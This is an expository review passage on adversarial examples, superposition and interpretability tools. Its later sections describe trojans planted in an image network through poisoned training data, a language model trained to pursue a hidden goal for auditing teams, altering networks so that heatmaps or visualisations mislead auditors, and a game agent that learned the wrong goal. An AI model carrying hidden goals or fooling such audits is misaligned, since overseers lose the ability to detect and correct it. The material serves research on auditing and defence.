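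Networks of several designs learn non-robust features, and networks trained on the mislabelled pictures scored 55% and 44% on a rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test, so the features are not just a quirk of one network or one test set. But they could still come from the way people collected, shrank and stored the pictures. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy photographs and it did badly on compressed files, which shows how much such details can matter. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the patterns depend on the training method. Testing the same patterns on pictures from different cameras and file formats would help to show whether they come from how the pictures were prepared.

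### Right for unfamiliar reasons

Calling a network's rule "wrong" can mean that the rule gives false answers, or only that a person would not use it. A rule that identifies cows by the grass around them fails for a cow on a beach. A rule that identifies birds by a faint pattern found in most photographs of birds is usually right about ordinary photographs, even though no person would recognise the pattern.

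A network that answers "car" after an attacker reverses the pattern in a picture of a bird is wrong, because people decide what a photograph shows. How a protein folds doesn't depend on human judgement, so a pattern that no scientist can recognise might lead to a correct prediction where experts are wrong. Buckner uses protein folding as an example because the AlphaFold system predicted it better than human experts, although whether its success depended on such patterns is speculation.

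Reliance on real patterns that people do not see makes a network's opacity harder to remove. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A method that highlights only things people recognise, such as a bird's beak, may reassure a user about an answer that depended on something else. Adversarial training pushes a network towards features that people can see, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and some of that loss may come from no longer using real patterns.

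## Superposition as an explanation from inside the network

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but another explanation of adversarial examples is how a network stores any kind of feature. If a layer has to represent thousands of features with a few hundred neurons, the features must share neurons, and an attacker can then create a false reading of one feature by slightly changing many others.

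### Reading one feature from a crowded layer

The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in d-dimensional space. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute and why they give their answers, often assume that every feature has its own direction in this space. The layer's activity h is then the sum of the directions of all the active features:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

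Here aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vᵢ is its direction, an arrow of length 1. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h and vⱼ, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results:

reading of j = aⱼ + sum of aᵢ · (vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i

The overlap vᵢ·vⱼ is 1 for features that point the same way, 0 for features at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The reading is therefore the feature's own activation plus the activations of the other features, each weighted by its overlap. Researchers call the false signal that these other features add "interference".

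In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

Suppose five features share a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart, so that neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. If feature 1 is absent and only one of its neighbours is active, at 0.5, feature 1 reads 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.155 instead of zero. The network can remove this error by subtracting a threshold of 0.2 and applying a ReLU. But if both neighbours are active at 0.5, feature 1 reads 0.309, and the ReLU outputs 0.109 even though feature 1 is absent.

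Interference can also hide a feature. If features 1 and 3 are both active at 0.5, each is read out as 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, and the threshold removes both.

Such errors are rare on ordinary inputs if features are rare. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, both neighbours of feature 1 are active together in only 0.25%, so these errors add little to the average loss. An attacker can search for these combinations, and a large layer has many more of them. If 1,000 features each overlap with an absent feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.01 adds 0.5 to the absent feature's reading. Goodfellow's linear explanation uses the same arithmetic for pixels.

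Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons do not prove that superposition occurs, because two features at right angles can both lie diagonally between the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the features do not overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features and by whether they can still be recovered.

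### A model small enough to check

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network whose features they had made up themselves. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

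h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training lowers the squared difference between x and x′. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the researchers could see exactly which features the layer stored and how much they overlapped.

When features were active most of the time, the network stored only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting them overlap. The overlapping features often formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at other sparsity levels they formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon, and training produced a slightly negative b, which works like the threshold of 0.2 above. A version without the ReLU never used superposition.

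In a network without superposition, the rebuilt value of feature 1 depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use all those small weights. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with changes of at most a tenth of the average input's L2 norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

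More data would not solve this problem. When features are rare, the network with the lowest loss on unlimited data still overlaps them. The toy model differs in this way from Schmidt's, where a learner becomes robust once it has seen enough examples. However, the toy model doesn't sort its inputs into categories, so an attack on it only makes its reconstruction of the input less accurate. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain these examples without superposition.

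### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, to test whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and whether vulnerability affects superposition. They first controlled superposition by varying sparsity, training 30 networks on features that ranged from always active to active 10% of the time. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 under the attack designed by Elhage and colleagues.

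When the attack was a single step along the gradient, vulnerability dropped at the point where the features formed opposite pairs. This may be because each feature then interferes with only one other, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it whenever the other feature is absent.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the networks, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make a network look more robust, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

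They then varied robustness instead, by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Many of the robust networks also resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had tried something similar and could eliminate superposition completely only with attacks as large as 80% of the input.

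For a real image network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions, but they had no way to change superposition directly and see whether robustness followed. Nobody has a list of ResNet18's features either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of a long list:

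z = ReLU(Uh + b)

h′ = Dz + c

Training makes h′ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. The columns of D are estimates of the feature directions. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, since crowded features should be harder to separate. They could think of no other cause. But activity that varies in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested such alternatives.

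The autoencoders also showed more active features in attacked pictures. In the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 126 features were active for ordinary pictures, 128 after a single-step attack, and 351 after a repeated-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by disturbing many features at once, but an autoencoder might use extra features for any activity unlike its training data.

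### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a toy network that sorts inputs into classes. Each input holds amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network passes the input through a layer with m dimensions, usually fewer than k, and then gives each class a score:

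h = Wₑx

score of class c = w_c·h

The researchers could work out the correct answer after any change, so they counted an attack as successful only if that answer had stayed the same.

To move the network's answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A change δ to the input raises it by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ. Among all changes of the same length, the one that raises it most points in the direction

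δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, evidence for a class entered the layer along roughly the same direction that the network used to compute the class's score. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap of its direction with the target class's direction minus its overlap with the original class's direction.

With the five directions in a plane, the best attack for moving the answer from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for classes 1 to 5 in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are neither the original nor the target. Suppose an input has evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2 and none for the others. Class 1 scores 0.624 and class 2 scores 0.555. Adding 0.07 to the evidence for class 3 changes these scores to 0.567 and 0.576, so the network's output changes to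 class 2 although class 1 still has the most evidence. If all the directions were at right angles, evidence for class 3 would affect neither score.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the changes given by this formula with those that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between two changes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. The match is close partly because this network is linear, so the gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly the direction in the formula, and the attack follows gradients.

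Their control experiments are better evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability:

- With as many dimensions as classes, the directions were at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.
- With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty.
- When the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged.

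The formula also gives a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

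### Overlapping classes in image networks

Classes unavoidably overlap in the last layer of many real networks. ResNet18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories from 512 dimensions, which cannot hold 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. These directions are the weights of the last layer, so researchers can measure their overlap without an autoencoder.

Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, on four image datasets, with a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the scores. They checked whether the overlaps predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects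 was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Some of this trend is expected, since an attack can move the activity of a two-dimensional layer in only a few directions.

A network can also be crowded without a narrow layer. Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network with weight decay, a common method that keeps weights small. As they increased the weight decay, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

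Another result counts against overlap between classes as the main cause of fragility in these networks. Widening the narrow layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures improved much more, from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the fragility does not come from a general lack of capacity. Since removing most of the overlap in the last layer barely improved accuracy under attack, the attacks may have exploited interference in earlier layers, or something other than interference.

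When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of photographs, different runs arranged the CIFAR-10 classes in different orders, so similar class arrangements could not explain transfer between networks like these. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Robust networks with more features

If networks become robust by giving up superposition, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure that does not require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer with N neurons and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. Then they compute

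H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

F = e^H

ψ = F/N

H is the entropy of the shares, which is high when many features share the activity evenly. F is the number of effective features. Four equally active features give F = 4, but if one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues say that a layer uses superposition when ψ is above 1. In 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a value calculated directly from the weights.

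They then applied it to networks adversarially trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The number of effective features went up in some networks and down in others:

- In tasks with two classes, it rose to as much as twice its original value.
- In tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- Among simple digit networks, the narrowest lost features in every task and the widest gained them, even with ten classes.
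- In a full-width ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. The growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity has to drop some features. Some results don't fit this pattern. In three-class tasks, for example, mild adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it.

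These results refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They are weaker evidence against interference as a cause of fragility, because F depends on how evenly activity is spread, not on the angles between features. A wide layer could use more features without making them overlap more. A network could also become robust in some other way while its superposition increased.

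The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings. When the pressure to keep features inactive was weak, the count kept growing as the researchers lengthened the autoencoder's list of features, apparently because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings instead of treating F as a literal count.

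### Which features adversarial training removes

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features disappear when adversarial training does reduce superposition. The model again had 100 features and 20 dimensions, but 30 features were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of at most 0.2, to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinarily trained network dropped none at two of those levels.

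The result is less surprising given the size of the attack, which was limited to a tenth of the average input's L2 norm. When each feature is active in 10% of inputs, that limit is about 0.9, more than four times the highest value a weak feature can take. An attack could easily erase a weak feature or make an absent one seem present. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently removes more features than ordinary training. The network only rebuilds its input, so its weak features do not predict a label, whereas non-robust features do by definition. Elimadi accepts that the weak features only approximate non-robust ones.

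The experiment still suggests a different interpretation of Gorton and Lewis's results. Adversarial training may remove features that an attacker can easily change, and superposition may decrease only because fewer features remain. The decrease would then be a by-product of the network becoming robust and might contribute little to its robustness. Both explanations can be partly true, because the features the network dropped also tended to have more harmful interference than the ones it kept.

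### Comparing the four studies

The studies use the word "superposition" for different quantities, which do not have to change together.

| Study | Quantity measured | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | Features per dimension, from the weights | Falls |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Error of a sparse autoencoder | Falls |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Overlap between class directions | Not tested |
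| Bereska and colleagues | Effective features per neuron, from entropy | Rises or falls |
| Elimadi, toy models | Features per dimension and number of features stored | Falls |

Two of these measures can differ widely, as Elimadi's made-up features show. Dropping the weak features reduces the number of features from 100 to 30. But the weak features account for only about 7% of the total activity, so even with a perfect autoencoder, the entropy measure would fall only from about 41 effective features to 30. The two results for ResNet-18 may not conflict either, because Gorton and Lewis studied networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and Bereska and colleagues would expect such a demanding task to push a network towards fewer features.

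The studies provide strong evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples. In toy networks, where researchers know every feature, adding overlap between features makes attacks easier, and removing it can eliminate them. The evidence that superposition is the main cause in real networks is much weaker. The best test would be to reduce superposition in a real network without adversarial training and see whether the network becomes robust. Stevinson and colleagues came closest when they widened the last layer of their image classifiers, but robustness barely improved. Adversarial examples also have other causes, such as the wrong labels in Nakkiran's experiment and the sensitivity that convolutional networks can have before any training.

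Superposition is compatible with the idea that networks rely on non-robust features, because it concerns how a network stores patterns rather than which patterns it uses. On Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

Evidence from language models is still indirect. Elimadi's later paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), continued training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, with and without attacks on the numbers that represent its input text. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activity of the attack-trained, more robust version with 2.65% less error. In a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active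 for that version. However, the robust version's activity was also concentrated in fewer directions, which could make it easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

*Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports that interference patterns shared by two small language models could also be used to change the outputs of much larger ones, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. These experiments intervened on the models rather than searching for misleading text. They suggest that different language models have similar patterns of interference, but not that these patterns cause the mistakes that irrelevant sentences produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

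## Whether looking inside can reveal failures before they happen

One way to test a claim about the inside of a network, such as superposition, is to use it to predict what the network will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. For safety, the most useful prediction is of a failure that ordinary testing has missed. If a tool suggests that a network recognises cows by the grass around them, anyone can check by showing it a cow on sand. An explanation that looks sensible still needs a test like this, because the network may have reached its answer in some other way.

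### Heatmaps and the horse pictures

A heatmap colours each part of a picture according to how much it mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, so pixels with steep slopes get bright colours. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself. It starts with the score for a category, such as "horse", and works backwards through the layers. At each neuron, it splits that neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a share of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, they get 6 and 2. The shares of the d input values add up to the original score:

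R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, both trained on the same collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags before. The held-out pictures had them too, so the test score could not reveal the problem.

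The researchers then checked the explanation by changing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" answer and hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had a different fault. It had learned to use padding at the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. People who inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories missed this. The researchers found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can look at a few typical cases from each group. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's answers.

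Researchers call such faults Clever Hans effects. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioners' faces, and could not answer without seeing them.

Heatmaps can reveal odd strategies that are not failures. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game at a superhuman level. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. This led the researchers to discover that the network scored endlessly by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch. The strategy is a good one in the video game, though a real table would end the turn. Someone could also have noticed it just by watching the games.

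### Faults in networks trained without labels

Many developers now add a small classifier for their own task to a network that someone else has trained on a huge collection without category labels. A fault in the original network can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults using a version of relevance propagation that explains why a network treats two pictures as similar.

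They first studied PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. It treated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar partly because both had writing on them. A classifier built on it scored 88.6% overall, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays without the disease from the more varied of its two data sources, a small sample of 10 out of 25. Breaking down the results by source would also have exposed the problem, but unlike the heatmaps, that requires knowing the sources.

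The other experiments are closer to real predictions. Heatmaps suggested that CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, was using a written logo to recognise garbage trucks, so the researchers added a logo to every truck picture. They also examined two systems that detect defects in manufactured goods by comparing each item with pictures of good ones. The heatmaps pointed to very fine detail in the background, so the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths out such detail. The systems did worse, even though the picture quality was better.

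| System and measure | Usual test | After the change | After the change, with a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, accuracy on trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Simple pixel comparison, defect score | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defect score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The defect score combines missed defects and false alarms, and a perfect detector gets 1. The share of defects the simple system missed rose from 4% to 26%. To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. For the defect detectors, they blurred the pictures slightly at the start.

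Three other networks lost at most 0.6 points when the logo appeared, so the logo did not just make the trucks harder to see. This result and the repairs are good evidence that the heatmaps showed the cause. PatchCore uses a deep network, but the simple pixel comparison does not.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Heatmaps explain a network's response to a particular input, while feature visualisation creates an input to show what a part of the network responds to. A program starts with random noise and uses the gradient to change the pixels in ways that raise the activation of a chosen neuron or combination of neurons. The result might look like fur, a wheel or an eye.

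In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues used this method to map InceptionV1, an ImageNet network. They recorded a layer's activity at one random spot in each of a million pictures and arranged the records so that similar ones were close together. They then divided the map into a grid and visualised the average activity in each square.

In a comparison of the squares that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark", one on the shark side looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball could make the network mistake a whale for a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale did change the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

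For each comparison, the researchers tried sets of ten pasted pictures on 1,000 photographs. The pasted pictures produced the intended wrong label about two times in five, or about half the time when placed in the best corner at the best size. As a control, the researchers also used patches of random noise, to check that the pictures were not just hiding part of the photograph. The success rate is far below that of patches an attacker computes directly. The researchers tested only one network, and they note that not every comparison reveals a usable patch. Still, the comparisons led to combinations that ordinary testing would be unlikely to try, such as a baseball next to a whale.

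### Neurons that read

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to words for it. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs. If writing can activate the same neuron as an object, adding writing to a picture should be able to change the label CLIP gives it.

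The researchers tested this by printing a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted it as a success when the network's top answer became the intended wrong one.

| Text on the picture | Intended wrong label | Success rate | How the researchers chose the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | from a neuron |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | by trying category names |
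| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | from a neuron |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | from a neuron |

The texts covered only 7% to 8% of the pixels. Handwritten text can also work, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that such an attack requires only pen and paper.

Researchers could also find this weakness without examining the neurons. Trying out category names produced effective attacks, including "pizza", "iPod" and "rifle". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify pictures. Examining the neurons helped by leading them to words such as "meow", which a search through category names would have missed because it is not the name of any category.

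### Editing a game-playing agent

CoinRun is a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a network to choose the character's moves and estimate the chance of success. They used a type of heatmap to identify which objects, as represented in a middle layer, raised or lowered this estimate. The network failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, an enemy briefly hid a saw blade from view, and the network had no memory of earlier frames.

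Explaining past failures is easier than predicting new ones, so the researchers also edited the weights to stop the network from using its signal for saw blades. If they had identified the signal correctly, the character should hit saw blades more often but otherwise behave as before. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by saw blades rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures did not increase. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, probably because enemies can turn round.

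The explanation was correct but incomplete. When the researchers made the saw blades invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edited network did much better, so it must have had other ways of detecting saw blades.

The same tools did not reveal a more serious fault in advance. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

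The heatmaps had shown the coin raising the network's estimate of success. But when the coin is always at the end, "get the coin" and "get to the end" lead to the same behaviour, so it is easy to infer the wrong goal from a heatmap made on those levels. When Koch and colleagues applied the tools to levels where the coin had been moved, they found that it generally no longer raised the estimate. In one game that they followed throughout, the estimate rose far more when the character was about to reach the wall on the right. The tools helped explain the failure, but only after someone had thought to move the coin.

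In a reply to the post, Hilton gave another reason for caution. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Even if a feature gives coins only a little weight, coins may appear in most of those pictures and make it look like a coin detector.

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to follow features through many layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces parts of the network with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, estimates how much each active feature affects later ones, and diagrams the main effects from input to output. Researchers can then change a feature and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. It did when they swapped Texas for California and when they swapped entries in the addition table. But the model had answered the original questions correctly, so these experiments confirmed a mechanism but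 did not predict a failure that users would have encountered.

### Explanations that mislead

A heatmap can look convincing but reveal almost nothing about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test that replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer from the output back. Everything the network learned is in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights change. For example, if the gradient is used to explain the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the explanation is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do.

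Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which works like a gradient heatmap but discards negative values on the way back through the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that its heatmaps stayed similar even when the whole network was random, and describes it as essentially an edge detector. The method highlights a bird's outline because the outline is in the picture, regardless of what the network has learned about birds.

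Other methods passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different heatmaps when the weights were randomised. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and still explain them poorly.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse and truck findings, still contained the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. A heatmap that neatly outlines an animal is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises the animal by its shape. The finding about the source tag still stands, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting and pasting the tag. These heatmaps are more useful for raising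 suspicions that someone can then check than for giving reassurance.

Attackers can also target the explanation itself. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) changed pictures in ways people could not see, drastically altering the heatmap while leaving the network's label the same. They did this for several widely used explanation methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) explains that an ordinary attack pushes a picture across the boundary between two categories, whereas this one moves it along the boundary, so the answer stays the same while the explanation changes. An auditor who relied on heatmaps of pictures chosen by someone else could therefore miss a shortcut.

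Feature visualisation has similar problems. Robert Geirhos and others showed in 2023 that a developer can alter a network so that its visualisations show unrelated images while its answers to ordinary photographs stay almost the same. This works because the synthetic images differ from photographs, so the network can process them differently. The method can also fail without tampering. For most layers of the CoinRun network, it produced only featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network relies on small arrangements of pixels that are useful in the game but have unpredictable effects in other images.

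Sparse autoencoders may also be unreliable on unusual inputs, which could explain some of the extra features that activated in Gorton and Lewis's autoencoders on attacked pictures.

### Faults planted on purpose

Successful examples do not show how often a tool works, because researchers rarely publish the cases in which they found nothing. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting faults and measuring how often the tools helped people find them.

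They planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet network. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. They came in three kinds:

- A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- A style trojan responds to the look of the whole picture. Repainting a photograph to resemble elephant skin always produced the answer "ice cream".
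- A natural-feature trojan responds to an ordinary object. A fork in the picture led to "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

To plant the triggers, the researchers altered about one in 3,000 of the training pictures or their labels for each patch or style. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 points, and an ordinary test would not have revealed the triggers.

The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on an easy task. They gave each method a picture that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether the heatmap highlighted it. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. A real audit would be harder, because nobody would have a picture containing the trigger.

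The second task was to find the triggers without such pictures. Nine tools created images meant to resemble the triggers, and 1,000 people tried to identify the real trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine tools. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People did clearly better than that with the best tools, but no tool raised their average success rate above 50%. Those who saw all the tools' images did best, but their lead was not statistically significant. No tool helped much with the style trojans.

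Visualising the internal neurons that most supported the wrong answer worked less well than visualising the output for that answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through the joint activity of many neurons, and that single neurons also respond to many irrelevant things.

These results probably overstate how well the tools would work in a real audit, where there is no list of eight possible answers. Networks also learn planted trojans unusually strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. But the results probably understate the tools' value to experts, since an expert who could run further experiments might do better than a member of the public looking at ten pictures. Casper and colleagues also warn that 12 trojans are a small sample, and that a tool that fails on them may still be useful for something else.

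In a more realistic exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams try to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data were among the tools that helped, so the exercise is better evidence for giving auditors full access than for interpretability alone.

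### Why robust networks are easier to interpret

Feature visualisation and adversarial attacks use almost the same calculation. Both keep the weights fixed and follow the gradient to change the picture. In an ordinary network, the easiest way to activate a neuron is often a faint pattern that means nothing to a person, so visualisations tend to look like noise. Carter and colleagues avoided this by requiring each image to keep activating the neuron when they shifted, rotated or resized it slightly. Such constraints make the image clearer, but it then partly reflects the researchers' choices.

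Adversarial training removes much of the problem, because a network that resists small changes cannot respond strongly to a faint pattern. Only a change that people can see will activate one of its neurons. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that visualisations of adversarially trained networks are much easier to recognise and describe, even when they are made without the usual constraints.

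But explanations of a robust network do not apply to an ordinary one that relies on additional patterns. Developers who switch to the robust version usually lose several points of accuracy. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training, but it did not produce clear visualisations for CoinRun.

More varied training may be another way to make networks easier to interpret. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 CoinRun levels, the networks completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of the networks' features to be interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. A network trained on few levels can memorise irrelevant background details, but memorising them no longer works when there are many levels. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the general link between variety and interpretability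 "highly unproven".

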